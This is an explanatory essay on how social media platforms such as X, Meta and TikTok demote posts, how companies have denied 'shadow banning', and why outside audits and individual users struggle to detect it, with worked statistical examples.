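A demoted post usually looks unchanged to the person who posted it, unless the platform adds a notice. What other people see depends on the form of demotion.

| Form of demotion | What a follower sees | What a stranger sees |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from recommendations | The post, in the feed as usual | Nothing in the feed, but the post is on the author's profile |
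| Exclusion from search results | The post, in the feed but not in search | Possibly a recommendation, but nothing in search |
| Exclusion from search suggestions | The post, in the feed as usual | No suggestion while typing, but the full name finds the account |
| Reply hidden behind a click | The reply, after clicking to show more | The same |
| Lower ranking score | The post further down, perhaps too far to reach | A recommendation less often, or never |
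| Restriction to the author's profile | The post only on the profile | The same |
| Full invisibility | Nothing | Nothing |

Exclusion from recommendations is easy to mistake for a loss of popularity. As Antipov points out, regular followers keep reacting to the author's posts, but new viewers stop arriving. The loss of viewers also grows over time, because people who never see a post can't share it or follow its author.

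YouTube can leave a video out of the pool of candidates for recommendation or keep it in the pool with a lower score. It will never recommend an excluded video, however far the viewer scrolls, but a video with a lower score can still reach someone whose viewing history matches it closely. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, adds that a platform can apply either treatment to only some viewers, for example by age or region.

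Restricting a post to its author's profile is much harsher, because it removes the post from the feeds of people who chose to follow that author. X's *Our range of enforcement options* lists this among the penalties for breaking X's rules, along with removal from both the "For you" and "Following" timelines.

### A label or a low score

A platform may show a post to fewer people because a rule applies to it or because a trained model predicts that people will react badly to it. The platform is likely to have a record of the reduction only if a rule caused it.

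When a rule applies, X attaches a visibility label to the post or account. A separate system then shows the post, puts it behind a warning or drops it. This filtering happens after ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X selects 50 posts for a feed that will display 35, so that it can replace the ones it drops. Because the label is stored under a name, X can count it, disclose it or remove it on appeal.

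A low score can push a post far down the feed even if nobody has classed it as spam or abuse. X predicts how each viewer will react to a post, then weights and adds up those predictions. If the negative reactions outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the total into a narrow range just above zero, below every post with a positive total. Under the published weights, a post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would fall into that range once the predicted chance of a report passed about 1 in 3,900, ignoring other reactions. The predictions for another viewer might be quite different.

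X's code can also set a reply's ranking score to zero without labelling the reply. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, Clayton Bax's reading of the August 2026 code, describes how the software handles a reply it classifies as spam. The software sets the reply's ranking score to zero and labels it RiskyHighVizReply. If the reply comes from a government account or one with a high internal reputation score, the software skips the label but, in some threads, still sets the ranking score to zero.

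Bax infers that those accounts would find no trace of the demotion in Under the Hood, X's tool for looking up labels. Bax had not seen the tool's output, but the inference fits a report that a Japanese developer downloaded from it. Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026) shows that the report has fields for labels on posts and on the account, but none for ranking scores. Only X knows how often the exemption applies.

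Outsiders also can't see the full definition of spam. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* reports that X withheld the main instructions for the language model that looks for coordinated spam, and that a comment in the code explains this was done to make the system harder to game. The published code does reveal some policy choices. For example, this check skips replies beneath posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers.

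### The labels in X's August 2026 code

Antipov describes labels for spam, malicious links, sexual content, violent images, abuse, incitement to hatred, violent speech, breaches of the civic-integrity rules, hacked accounts and impersonation.

The effect of a label often depends on whether the viewer follows the author. Posts that X labels as "high-recall" spam, malicious links or certain kinds of sexual content can remain visible to followers while X keeps them out of recommendations. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X applies to posts from strangers and skips for posts from followed accounts.

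"High recall" means that the filter is set to catch as much spam as possible, even if it mislabels more harmless posts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are spam. A cautious filter might catch 60 of them and mislabel 5 harmless posts. A high-recall filter might catch 95 and mislabel 200, so about two-thirds of the posts it labels would be harmless. Hiding those 200 from followers would take away posts they had asked to see, so X hides labeled posts only from people who don't follow the account. People whose harmless posts are mislabeled still lose any new audience.

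According to Roboin Blog's report for July 2026, X had put the high-recall spam label on 2 of the 383 posts from one developer's account. The label's stated effect was to hide those posts from recommendations to non-followers. The account itself had no labels. Because this is only one account, the 0.5% figure can't be used to estimate how common the label is.

Two other labels also limit what followers see. FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY keeps a post out of the home feed and puts it behind a warning everywhere else. FOSNR_CIVIC_INTEGRITY can restrict a post to the author's own page.

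FOSNR probably stands for "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach". Twitter used that slogan when it announced its policy of restricting posts instead of removing them, as iMore's *Twitter says your tweets will have limited visibility* reported. At first, X applied these restrictions only to hateful conduct. It later extended them to abuse and harassment, civic integrity and violent content, according to X's *California Terms of Service Report*. The company says that it tells both authors and viewers when it limits a post for breaking its rules, and that authors can appeal.

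Bax found that X's code allows a label to expire on a set date or to be limited to certain countries or viewers, though nothing Bax read showed how X sets these limits. Two people could therefore check the same post and honestly disagree about whether X is hiding it.

### What platforms decline to recommend

X's *Our approach to recommendations* states the principle behind most of these rules, that people have a right to speak but no right to have X amplify them. The company tries not to recommend "marginally abusive" posts, promotion of weapons or regulated drugs, some hacked material, and posts from certain state-affiliated media. It also holds back posts that its software has flagged as possible violations but no person has reviewed, and it acknowledges that some of these flags may be wrong.

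Meta has gone further in limiting recommendations based on quality. Gillespie found that Facebook declined to recommend clickbait, contest giveaways, unoriginal material and news of unclear origin, as well as borderline content and harmful misinformation. Meta has also changed its rules on politics several times. In early 2024 it stopped recommending political posts by default on Instagram and Threads from accounts users did not follow. In January 2025 it reversed that policy and announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and the demotions based on fact-checks.

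TikTok said in its 2022 guidelines that it might limit the distribution of spam, videos under review, and videos that could upset or shock a general audience. In 2024 it added that accounts that repeatedly posted videos ineligible for recommendation could temporarily become ineligible themselves. This penalty matters more on TikTok than on Facebook or X because TikTok creators can't rely as much on their followers for views.

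All these lists use terms that require judgement, such as "marginally", "low-quality" and "upsetting". A reader can learn from the lists which subjects are risky but can't predict how a company will treat a particular post.

### Why platforms demote instead of removing

Demotion is easiest to defend when it is used against spam. A filter that works on millions of posts will make mistakes, and hiding a harmless post from strangers does less damage than deleting it. Demotion also lets a company respond to a new hoax before it has written a rule for it, or while a person checks what the software flagged.

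In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook's research suggested that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. He argued that if Facebook banned more, posts just inside the new limit would become the popular ones. Reducing the reach of posts near the limit would remove the incentive to write them.

Gillespie is not convinced by this theory of human taste. He notes that it lets Facebook act responsibly without accepting any responsibility, because it presents the demand for provocative posts as natural. A feed that ranked posts by something other than engagement might not have this problem. But if a feed does rank by engagement, Zuckerberg's penalty makes sense because it counteracts the reward that the ranking gives to provocative posts.

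People inside the companies gave Gillespie less noble reasons for demoting posts instead of removing them. Removing a post invites accusations of censorship, especially from conservative politicians and commentators, while demoting it attracts much less attention. Gillespie adds that the company can keep earning advertising money from people who seek the post out.

### The objections

The most common objection to demotion is that it is secret. Authors can see when a post has been deleted, but a demoted post just seems to do badly, and they can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. Gillespie wrote in 2022 that companies left demotion out of their transparency reports, and that nobody could say how many people a demoted post would otherwise have reached. X's notices and its Under the Hood tool partly address this objection, but only where a label exists.

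Secrecy also leaves room for platforms to reduce visibility for political reasons. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues note in *Revealing The Secret Power* that a tool for limiting harmful posts can also suppress dissent. Conservatives have long accused platforms of limiting their reach, and since the Israel–Hamas war began, hundreds of users have accused Instagram of censoring posts in support of Palestinians, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024). Sex workers and Black users have made similar complaints. These accusations don't prove that platforms demoted the posts, and any demotion may have had a nonpolitical reason.

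X says it does not limit posts because of their authors' views. But X also says, in *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited*, that its ranking considers who blocks or mutes an author. Political opponents who block readily could therefore still lower an author's reach.

Gillespie concludes that demotion deserves the same scrutiny as removal. He accepts that platforms can't avoid selecting what people see, and calls reduction possibly the most mature step they have taken. But he worries that a few private companies make the selection out of public view, and that groups already marginalized by older media will lose most from it. Disclosure would address much of that worry, though the details that help honest authors would also help spammers.

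### How companies denied "shadow banning"

In July 2018, several prominent Republicans were missing from Twitter's search suggestions. President Trump accused the company of shadow banning. According to Engadget's *Twitter again says it doesn't 'shadow ban'* (2018), Twitter said the fault had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts worldwide. The company's head of product blamed the software that judged how accounts behaved.

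Twitter also publicly denied shadow banning, which it defined as "deliberately making someone's content undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it", without that person's knowledge. It said users could always see tweets from the accounts they followed, although they might have to go to the author's profile to find them. By Twitter's definition, a post could disappear from search, recommendations and even followers' feeds without being shadow-banned. *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018), a blog post that quotes the statement, objected that authors still saw their own tweets and so couldn't know that others were missing them.

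The definition matches how early forums used the term. But Gillespie observes that it lets companies truthfully deny shadow banning while admitting elsewhere to policies that most users would call shadow banning. He therefore prefers the word "reduction", which is harder to deny by narrowing its definition.

Instagram followed a similar course. According to Tubefilter (2020), its head, Adam Mosseri, had said that shadow banning "is not a thing" there. By April 2019, however, the company was already demoting posts it considered inappropriate. In June 2020, after complaints from Black users, Mosseri described the concern as "filtering people without transparency, and limiting their reach as a result" in *Ensuring Black Voices are Heard* (Mosseri, 2020). He didn't say Instagram had done this, but he promised to review its filters for bias and publish more about what it avoids recommending.

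Twitter's own records provided the clearest evidence against its denial. In December 2022, after Musk bought the company and gave selected journalists access, Bari Weiss published screenshots of internal account pages. They showed a "Search Blacklist" tag on the conservative commentator Dan Bongino, a "Do Not Amplify" tag on the activist Charlie Kirk and a "Trends Blacklist" tag on Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed COVID lockdowns. Staff called the practice "visibility filtering", a name X's 2026 code still uses.

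These tags were shadow bans in the ordinary sense, and were compatible with the 2018 statement only because it defined the term narrowly. The screenshots don't establish political bias, because Weiss published only a handful of examples. Without a count of tagged accounts on each side and the reasons for the tags, nobody can tell whether Twitter treated conservatives more harshly than others who behaved the same way.

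X is now more open about reducing posts' visibility but still avoids the term "shadow ban". Roboin Blog noted that X's August 2026 announcement of Under the Hood referred instead to labels that might limit visibility.

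## Tests for shadow bans from outside the platform

The account pages that Bari Weiss published showed that Twitter had secretly limited some accounts, but not how many, or whether it treated one political side more harshly. To try to find out, some researchers without access to internal records checked whether accounts were missing from places where strangers should have been able to find them, such as search results. Others looked for posts with suspiciously few views.

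### Looking for visible symptoms

The website Shadowban.eu let anyone check a Twitter account for four signs of a shadow ban. It tested whether the account's tweets appeared in search, whether its name came up as a suggestion as someone typed, whether other people could see its replies, and whether they had to click "Show more replies" to see them.

In *Setting the record straighter on shadow banning* (2021), Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for visibility limits of this kind and found them on roughly one in 40. They then tested Twitter's explanation that the limits were bugs. Random bugs should be no more common among people who interact with one another than among anyone else. If bugs affected one account in 40, a user who interacted with 40 accounts would find one of them affected on average, and the chance of finding five or more would be about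 1 in 300. The researchers found that restricted accounts occurred in groups that interacted, which made random bugs a statistically unlikely explanation.

Other kinds of bug could still explain the clusters. In 2018 Twitter blamed the software that judged how accounts behaved. Accounts that interact tend to behave alike, so a fault in that software could produce clusters, and so could a deliberate policy against networks of spammers. The clusters don't show which of these happened, or whether politics played a part.

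Later researchers have drawn different lessons from this study. Galeazzi and colleagues cite its finding of widespread traces of intervention. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, cite its argument that much of the public evidence does not hold up under careful definition and measurement. Both readings are consistent with a rate of one in 40. At that rate, most people who suspect a shadow ban would be wrong, but a platform with 200 million users would have 5 million restricted accounts.

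In *Silenced on social media*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) studied who was affected, using a stratified random sample of about 25,000 American accounts. They ran usernames through Shadowban.eu five times in June and July 2020 and once in June 2021. Shadow bans were rare. In an early version, *An audit of Twitter’s shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021), 6.2% of 41,092 accounts had at least one of the four symptoms at least once. This isn't comparable with the figure of one in 40, because some accounts were tested several times and so had several chances to fail.

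Twitter was more likely to shadow ban accounts that behaved like bots and less likely to shadow ban verified or older accounts. It was also more likely to hide an account's replies behind a click if the account posted offensive tweets or tweets about politics, whether from the left or the right.

The early version shows why counting all four symptoms as one thing can mislead. Accounts that tweeted about politics were more likely to have their replies hidden behind a click but less likely to be missing from search suggestions. Bot-like accounts showed the opposite pattern. The team's later poster, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, reported that hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with restrictions in 2020 but not in 2021.

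These findings count against the claim that Twitter hid only conservatives' replies in those years. They provide little evidence about the politicians and commentators who complained the loudest, since a random sample of ordinary users contains hardly any of them. The four checks also can't detect whether Twitter has left an account out of recommendations or ranked it lower, so Charlie Kirk's account, which Twitter had tagged "Do Not Amplify", might have passed all of them.

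### Why these tests stopped working

Shadowban.eu was already defunct when *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* described the mistrust that secret demotion had caused. Twitter then cut off most of the access that a replacement could have used. It announced that it would charge for its programming interface from 9 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). In April it removed search for people who weren't logged in, and a few months later it required people to log in to view any of the site, according to TVNewsCheck's *Twitter has started blocking unregistered users*. MobileSyrup (2023) found that from 5 July people without an account could again open a single tweet from a link, but couldn't see the replies to it or the author's full profile.

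Testing for symptoms of a shadow ban requires a neutral viewer. A logged-in account isn't neutral because what X hides can depend on who is looking and from where. Some sites still offer a search check. SuperX describes the result of its *Twitter Shadowban Test* as indicative, not an official signal from X.

### Views per follower

Twitter introduced public view counts in 2022, which gave researchers a way to look for demotion without knowing what form it took. Galeazzi and colleagues used them to study more than 40 million tweets, some about military aid to Ukraine from the winter of 2022–23 and the rest about the 2024 US election. Since popular accounts get more views whatever the platform does, they divided each tweet's views by its author's followers:

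P-score = views / followers

A tweet with 2,000 views from an account with 10,000 followers has a P-score of 0.2. The table gives the median scores for the main comparisons. "Prominent accounts" are those Galeazzi and colleagues picked as leading voices on each side.

| Comparison | Ukraine tweets | US election tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets without a link | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| Tweets linking to a news site | 0.033 | 0.012 |
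| Ordinary accounts, by side | Supporters of aid 0.118, opponents 0.136 | Trump supporters 0.049, opponents 0.048 |
| Prominent accounts, by side | Supporters of aid 0.479, opponents 0.499 | Trump supporters 0.280, opponents 0.358 |
| Two well-known accounts | Kyiv Independent 0.084, RT 0.007 | Donald Trump 0.132, Kamala Harris 0.030 |

Links made the most consistent difference to a tweet's score. Tweets without links scored roughly eight times as high as tweets with them in the Ukraine data and four times as high in the election data. Among tweets that linked to news sites, no political leaning consistently scored higher than the others, and tweets linking to unreliable sites did not consistently score lower than those linking to reliable ones.

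The differences between political camps were not statistically significant for either ordinary or prominent accounts. Low scores also did not cluster in the way that the restrictions found by Le Merrer and colleagues had. An account's score was almost unrelated to the scores of the accounts that retweeted or replied to it.

Galeazzi and colleagues conclude that X's algorithm systematically penalizes links and that it probably altered the visibility of particular accounts, such as the Russian state broadcaster RT. They don't claim the motive was ideological.

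### What else could lower the score

RT's low score has a known cause. From August 2020 until 6 April 2023, Twitter's published rules ruled out recommending or amplifying state-affiliated media, according to *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab. Every tweet in the Ukraine data dates from that period. Twitter had also kept state-controlled outlets out of search results since 2020, according to Semafor's *Twitter is no longer policing Russian and Chinese state-backed media* (2023). The Russian foreign ministry's account also scored low for its size, and Twitter had announced in April 2022 that it would stop amplifying Russian government accounts, as The Independent reported in *Twitter to stop amplifying Russian government accounts along with other major changes*. These demotions weren't shadow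 bans, because Twitter had announced them.

This is partly encouraging for the method, because the P-score picked out two accounts that Twitter was demoting. But the size of the gap doesn't measure the effect of the demotion. ABS-CBN's *Twitter to comply with EU sanctions on Russian state media* reports that Twitter said it would comply with sanctions requiring it to withhold RT from users in the EU. Russia had also throttled access to Twitter. Followers in the EU and Russia still counted in the denominator even if they could no longer see the tweets.

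Follower counts distort other comparisons too. An old account may have thousands of followers who no longer log in, and an account that bought followers may have thousands of fake ones. Both get a low score without being demoted. Galeazzi and colleagues say that dividing by followers adjusts for inflation by bots. That works if bots inflate the views, but bots that inflate the follower count lower the score.

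The gap in visibility between Trump and Harris is harder to explain, because both were presidential candidates. Galeazzi and colleagues used retweets per view to check whether Trump simply had more active followers. The median was 0.0025 for Trump and 0.0043 for Harris, so they judged his audience to be less active, which made his higher visibility look more suspicious.

That check has a flaw, because reaching strangers lowers retweets per view. Suppose an account has 10,000 followers, 1,000 of them see a tweet, and 10 retweet it. The P-score is 0.1 and there are 0.01 retweets per view. If 3,000 strangers also see the tweet and only 3 retweet it, the P-score rises to 0.4 and retweets per view fall to about 0.003. Trump's high P-score and low retweet rate are therefore what we would expect if his tweets spread far beyond his supporters. X might have caused that, but so might news coverage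 or opponents who replied to argue. Harris also had about twice as many tweets in the data (467 to Trump's 223), so her followers may have had less time for each one.

Tweets with links scored low whatever kind of site they led to, so Galeazzi and colleagues argue that a penalty is a more likely cause than a lack of interest. But readers might engage less with links of every kind. Someone who leaves X to read an article may never come back to like the tweet, and a ranking system that rewards likes would then show the tweet to fewer people even without a rule about links.

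Accounts that post links also differ from those that don't. One account that contributed heavily to the lowest scores posted 38 tweets a day, 97.5% of them with links. Its score might be low because of the links, the number of tweets or their quality.

### One dataset with two answers

In a study published in July 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay asked whether TikTok gave fewer views to one side of a political dispute. Ibrahim had earlier led the TikTok audit of the 2024 election, which recorded what the app recommended to test accounts. The new study shows how easily a comparison of view counts can go wrong, even with excellent data.

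The researchers chose 67 accounts before collecting any data. The accounts took opposing positions on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine, and had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers. From 3 to 28 April 2026, software read the public counters on their videos every hour, producing 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos. A vote among three language models then identified 940 videos as being about the three disputes. Only 21 of those used to compare accounts were about immigration enforcement, too few to support any conclusion about that dispute.

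They measured reach as plays per thousand followers, which is the P-score multiplied by a thousand. They compared the two sides three times, changing only what counted as one observation. The table shows the p-value for each comparison, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two sides didn't really differ and every observation were independent.

| What counts as one observation | Israel/Palestine | Trump |
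|---|---|---|
| An hourly reading | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ | Too small for the software to represent |
| A video | 0.0004 | 0.0000000004 |
| An account | 0.81 | 0.71 |

In the first row, pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump videos appear to have less reach than those on the other side, and the probability that chance explains the difference seems to be practically zero. The last row no longer shows evidence of a difference.

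The problem with the first row is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as separate evidence. A video with 50,000 plays at noon will have about 50,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no information, but the statistical test treats it as another video that did equally well.

Statisticians measure the damage with the design effect, the factor by which the apparent sample exceeds the real one:

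design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of readings per video, and ρ is how closely readings of the same video agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (perfectly). The 940 relevant videos had 173,050 readings, or about 184 each, and ρ was 0.98. The design effect is therefore 1 + 183 × 0.98, or about 180. Dividing 173,050 by 180 gives about 960, so the readings carry roughly as much information as 960 independent videos.

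Even 960 overstates the number of independent observations, because videos by the same person also share followers, style and posting habits. Ibrahim and Girmay assigned political sides to accounts, so the real comparison was between 13 pro-Israel and 12 pro-Palestinian accounts, and between 17 pro-Trump and 14 anti-Trump ones.

To check how often each method gives a false alarm, they randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times. Any significant difference between the shuffled groups is due to chance, and a sound test at the usual 5% threshold should produce one about 5% of the time. Comparing accounts produced one in about 4% of the shuffles, while comparing hourly readings produced one in 95%. An analyst who pooled the hourly readings would therefore have found an apparent shadow ban almost regardless of how the accounts were labelled.

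Pooling doesn't explain everything, because the estimated gap also shrank. Ibrahim and Girmay measured it with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random video or account from one side has more reach than one from the other, minus the chance that it has less. It runs from −1 to 1. On Israel and Palestine, delta was 0.24 when they compared videos and 0.06 when they compared accounts. This means that a pro-Israel video would have more reach in about 62% of random pairings, but a pro-Israel account in only 53%. One likely reason for the difference is that comparing videos gives more weight to accounts that post more, and the number of relevant videos per account ranged from 1 to 164.

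Published research has the same weakness. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a peer-reviewed comparison of 318 TikTok videos from the Israeli–Palestinian fighting of May 2021. The study treated every video as independent, although accounts on one side had about ten times as many followers on average as those on the other.

### Size, age and language

The two sides in the 2026 study also differed in ways that could create a gap in reach without any demotion.

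Differences in account size can distort comparisons of plays per follower. TikTok shows videos mostly to people who don't follow the author, so an account with more followers doesn't get proportionally more plays. In the Israel/Palestine group, plays hardly rose with follower count. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one, so if both got the same number of plays, the pro-Palestinian account would have only 28% as many plays per follower. Dividing plays by followers, which is meant to correct for popularity, would therefore make the more popular side look suppressed.

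The videos also differed in age. Half of the pro-Israel videos were more than 128 hours old when the software first read them, while the typical pro-Palestinian video was less than an hour old. Pooling the hourly readings therefore meant comparing some videos that had been collecting views for days with others that had just appeared.

Language is the hardest factor to account for. The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israel accounts almost never did, so a gap between them could reflect the size of their potential audiences. When Ibrahim and Girmay kept only videos in English, the estimate reversed to slightly favour the pro-Palestinian side, but it was still not statistically significant.

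They also adjusted for followers and age in a model of individual videos that allowed for several coming from the same account. This again found no significant difference, but the estimates are very uncertain. Converted from logarithms, the estimate for Trump is 2.3 times as many plays for a pro-Trump video as for a comparable anti-Trump one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 6 times. For Israel and Palestine, the interval runs from less than half as many plays for pro-Israel videos as for pro-Palestine ones to more than five times as many. These intervals are probably too narrow because there were so few accounts.

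### What the TikTok study could have missed

Ibrahim and Girmay report no evidence of moderate-to-large suppression, but say that smaller effects remain possible. They can rule out a delta larger than about 0.5 on either topic. At 0.5, an account from the favoured side would have more reach in three pairings out of four, so even a delta below that limit could mean considerable unfairness. The study had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true delta of 0.5.

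The study also couldn't detect the demotion of single posts. Ibrahim and Girmay represented each account by its median video, and half of the accounts had five relevant videos or fewer. If TikTok had hidden the two least popular of someone's five videos, the median would not have moved. Because the study compared opposing sides, it would also have missed a policy that demoted both equally, such as a general limit on videos about Gaza.

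The one clear difference the study found was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more likes, shares and saves per view than their opponents, with deltas of 0.51 and 0.64. This shows that the design can detect large effects. Ibrahim and Girmay suggest that a more engaged audience better explains what people take for a shadow ban. But the objection to the comparison of Trump and Harris applies here in reverse. If TikTok stopped recommending someone's videos to strangers, the remaining viewers would mostly be fans, and reactions per view would rise. Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge that higher engagement doesn't rule out suppression, and only their separate finding on reach is evidence against it.

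These results don't conflict with Ibrahim's earlier audit, which found that TikTok showed Democratic-leaning test accounts a surplus of anti-Democratic videos. The audit measured who saw a video, while this study measured total plays, and a platform can change who sees a video without changing its total plays.

### What a sound test needs

Ibrahim and Girmay recommend that researchers first choose their independent unit and analyse the data at that level, account for size, age, language and region before attributing a gap to politics, and report how large an effect they could have missed. They also recommend committing to an analysis plan in advance, because so many choices are defensible. When they ran 24 reasonable versions of their own analysis, covering reach and engagement, 19 gave a significant result, not all in the same direction.

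The P-score study meets only some of these requirements.

| Requirement | Galeazzi and colleagues' study |
|---|---|
| Independent units | Met for political camps, which it compared by account. Not met for links and topics, where it pooled tweets |
| Account size | Partly met. It divided views by followers and grouped prominent accounts by size |
| Age of posts | Met for the Ukraine tweets, which were at least a month old at collection |
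| Language and region | Not met. It made no adjustment for where followers lived, which matters for RT |
| Plan fixed in advance | None mentioned |
| Size of effect it could have missed | Not reported |

The results from Galeazzi and colleagues fit the pattern we would expect from the TikTok study. They found no significant gap between political camps when they compared accounts, but when they pooled millions of tweets, they found differences with p-values too small to print. Even a trivial difference would be statistically significant in samples that large, so the p-values add little.

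The gap for links is considerable and appeared in two sets of tweets posted more than a year apart, so pseudoreplication alone is unlikely to explain it. Efstratiou and colleagues also found that accounts that posted links had lower visibility in Twitter's ranked feed. Comparing each account's tweets with and without links would remove the differences between accounts, but it wouldn't show whether X limits the reach of tweets with links or readers skip them.

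## Why users cannot easily tell whether they are shadow banned

Statistical audits compare groups of accounts, but someone who suspects a shadow ban wants to know about one account and usually has little evidence besides its view counts.

### How many people suspect it

In November 2021 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group in Washington, surveyed Americans about their experience of content moderation. Gabriel Nicholas published the results in April 2022. Of 1,006 social media users, 9.2% believed a platform had shadow banned them, according to Inforrm (2022). MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* gives the figures by platform as 8.1% of Facebook users, 4.1% of Twitter users, 3.8% of Instagram users and 3.2% of TikTok users.

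Of the people who suspected they had been shadow banned, 39% blamed their political views and 29% their positions on social issues, according to Thakur's *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*. When asked how they knew, 44% cited a fall in engagement and 42% said they had checked from a second account, according to Ibrahim and Girmay. About 93 people (9.2% of 1,006) had this suspicion, so those last two percentages represent roughly 41 and 39 respondents.

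The survey recorded users' suspicions, and nobody checked whether they were right. Users do not necessarily suspect shadow bans too often. The share of Twitter users who believed they had been affected was lower than the 6.2% of American accounts in which Jaidka and colleagues found at least one symptom of a shadow ban in 2020 and 2021. This comparison is rough because the samples and definitions differ. Even if the two shares were equal, the people who suspected a shadow ban might not be the people who had one.

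### Why the usual checks mislead

A fall in engagement has many possible causes besides a shadow ban. Fewer followers may be online, or the subject may interest them less. A change in the ranking formula can also reduce an author's views even if nobody targeted that author. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, who reads each release of X's code with the help of an AI model, reports four increases in the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. X says that it constantly runs experiments that may limit the reach of certain posts, and that technical faults can keep posts from appearing or detach replies from the post they answer.

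Checking from a second account is unreliable because that account gets its own personalized feed. A post may be missing because the software predicts that this viewer won't care about it. Search results can also differ between accounts, since X's "safe search" setting removes potentially sensitive posts. The check can give false reassurance too. If the second account follows the author, it may still receive posts that X hides only from non-followers. Finding a post in search also doesn't show that it is eligible for recommendation.

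Users learn least from their own screens, because a post normally looks the same to the person who wrote it whether or not the platform has demoted it. A patent that Meta filed in 2011 describes a system that would keep showing a blocked comment to its writer so that they wouldn't notice the block. A Meta spokesperson told Nicholas, for his essay *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem*, that the company's patents don't necessarily cover technology it uses.

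The Conversation suggests that users compare a post's engagement with what they normally get and ask other people to search for the post. These are sensible first steps, but both can go wrong in the ways just described. Interview studies cited by Ibrahim and Girmay found that users treat a gap in views between similar posts as definitive proof of a shadow ban.

### What a halving of views is worth as evidence

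Even a check that catches nearly every demoted account will mostly produce false alarms if demotion is rare. Suppose a hypothetical platform has demoted 20 of its 1,000 accounts. In a given month, views halve for 18 of the demoted accounts (90%) and, for ordinary reasons, for 147 of the others (15%).

| | Views halve | Views don't halve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demoted | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not demoted | 147 | 833 | 980 |
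| Total | 165 | 835 | 1,000 |

Views halved for 165 people, but the platform had demoted only 18 of them. The chance that a user in this position has been demoted is therefore 18/165, or about 11%. Written as probabilities, the calculation is:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.15) = 0.109

A second check helps if it provides separate information. Suppose a friend fails to find the post in search for 80% of the demoted accounts and 20% of the others. Among the 165 people whose views halved, the friend would fail to find posts from about 14 demoted accounts and 29 others, so the chance that a person with both signs has been demoted rises to 33%. Asking ten friends instead of one may add little, because whatever hid the post from the first friend, such as a shared search setting, may hide it from the rest.

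The starting rate of demotion matters just as much. Among people who post close to the limits of a platform's rules, it may be far higher than 2%. If the platform had demoted 200 of 1,000 such accounts, 180 of them and 120 of the other 800 would see their views halve, so an account whose views halved would have a 60% chance of having been demoted. A sex worker and a gardening enthusiast could therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same drop in views.

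The two demoted accounts whose views didn't halve are easy to overlook, and there may be many more like them, because a modest demotion is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in views. If the platform demotes an account in its first week, the user has no earlier view counts for comparison. Jay Bhattacharya also couldn't tell from his view counts that Twitter had put him on its "Trends Blacklist".

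### Folklore and denial

With no reliable test, users piece together explanations from one another's experience. Savolainen (2022), in *The shadow banning controversy*, analysed their discussions and called these explanations "algorithmic folklore", meaning beliefs about moderation that people pass on informally and that may conflict with the company's account. She described shadow banning as a "potentially non-existing" form of moderation. That was fair given the public evidence at the time, but Bari Weiss published Twitter's tags later that year.

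Kelley Cotter, who studied influencers on Instagram, put more of the blame on the company. She coined the term "black box gaslighting" for when a platform makes users doubt what they have correctly observed, using its authority as the only party that can see its algorithm. Inforrm lists technical glitches, dull posts, and chance as the usual explanations for reports of shadow bans. The example above shows why a company could give these explanations honestly in most cases. It could also give them dishonestly in the rest, and users could not tell the difference.

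The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes a study of people from marginalized groups who rejected the platforms' denials and tried to find out the facts for themselves. Their distrust has some basis. According to The Conversation, TikTok users reported in 2021 that the app flagged profiles containing the word "Black" as inappropriate. TikTok blamed a faulty filter meant to catch hate speech. If so, the users were right about what the software did, but TikTok had not intended it.

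### Complaints from opposite political sides

Human Rights Watch published the best-known collection of complaints about the suppression of Palestinian content, *Meta's Broken Promises*, in December 2023. It had invited people to send in cases from Facebook and Instagram, and reviewed 1,050 from October and November. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians, and the other was the removal of a post that supported Israel.

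These cases are good evidence that Meta suppressed legitimate speech, especially where it removed a post and notified the author. They can't show how often Meta did so, or whether supporters of Israel fared better, because the cases came from people who had heard of the project, felt wronged and chose to take part. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that its cases did not necessarily reflect the overall distribution. The evidence is weakest for shadow bans, one of the six kinds of restriction the report describes, because users typically inferred them from lower view counts.

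Some of those users had probably lost reach, but for a different reason than they inferred. In October 2023 Meta said a bug had cut the reach of Instagram Stories that reshared other posts, and that it affected accounts worldwide regardless of what they posted about. Such a bug doesn't target any political view, but it does more damage to a movement whose supporters mostly reshare posts.

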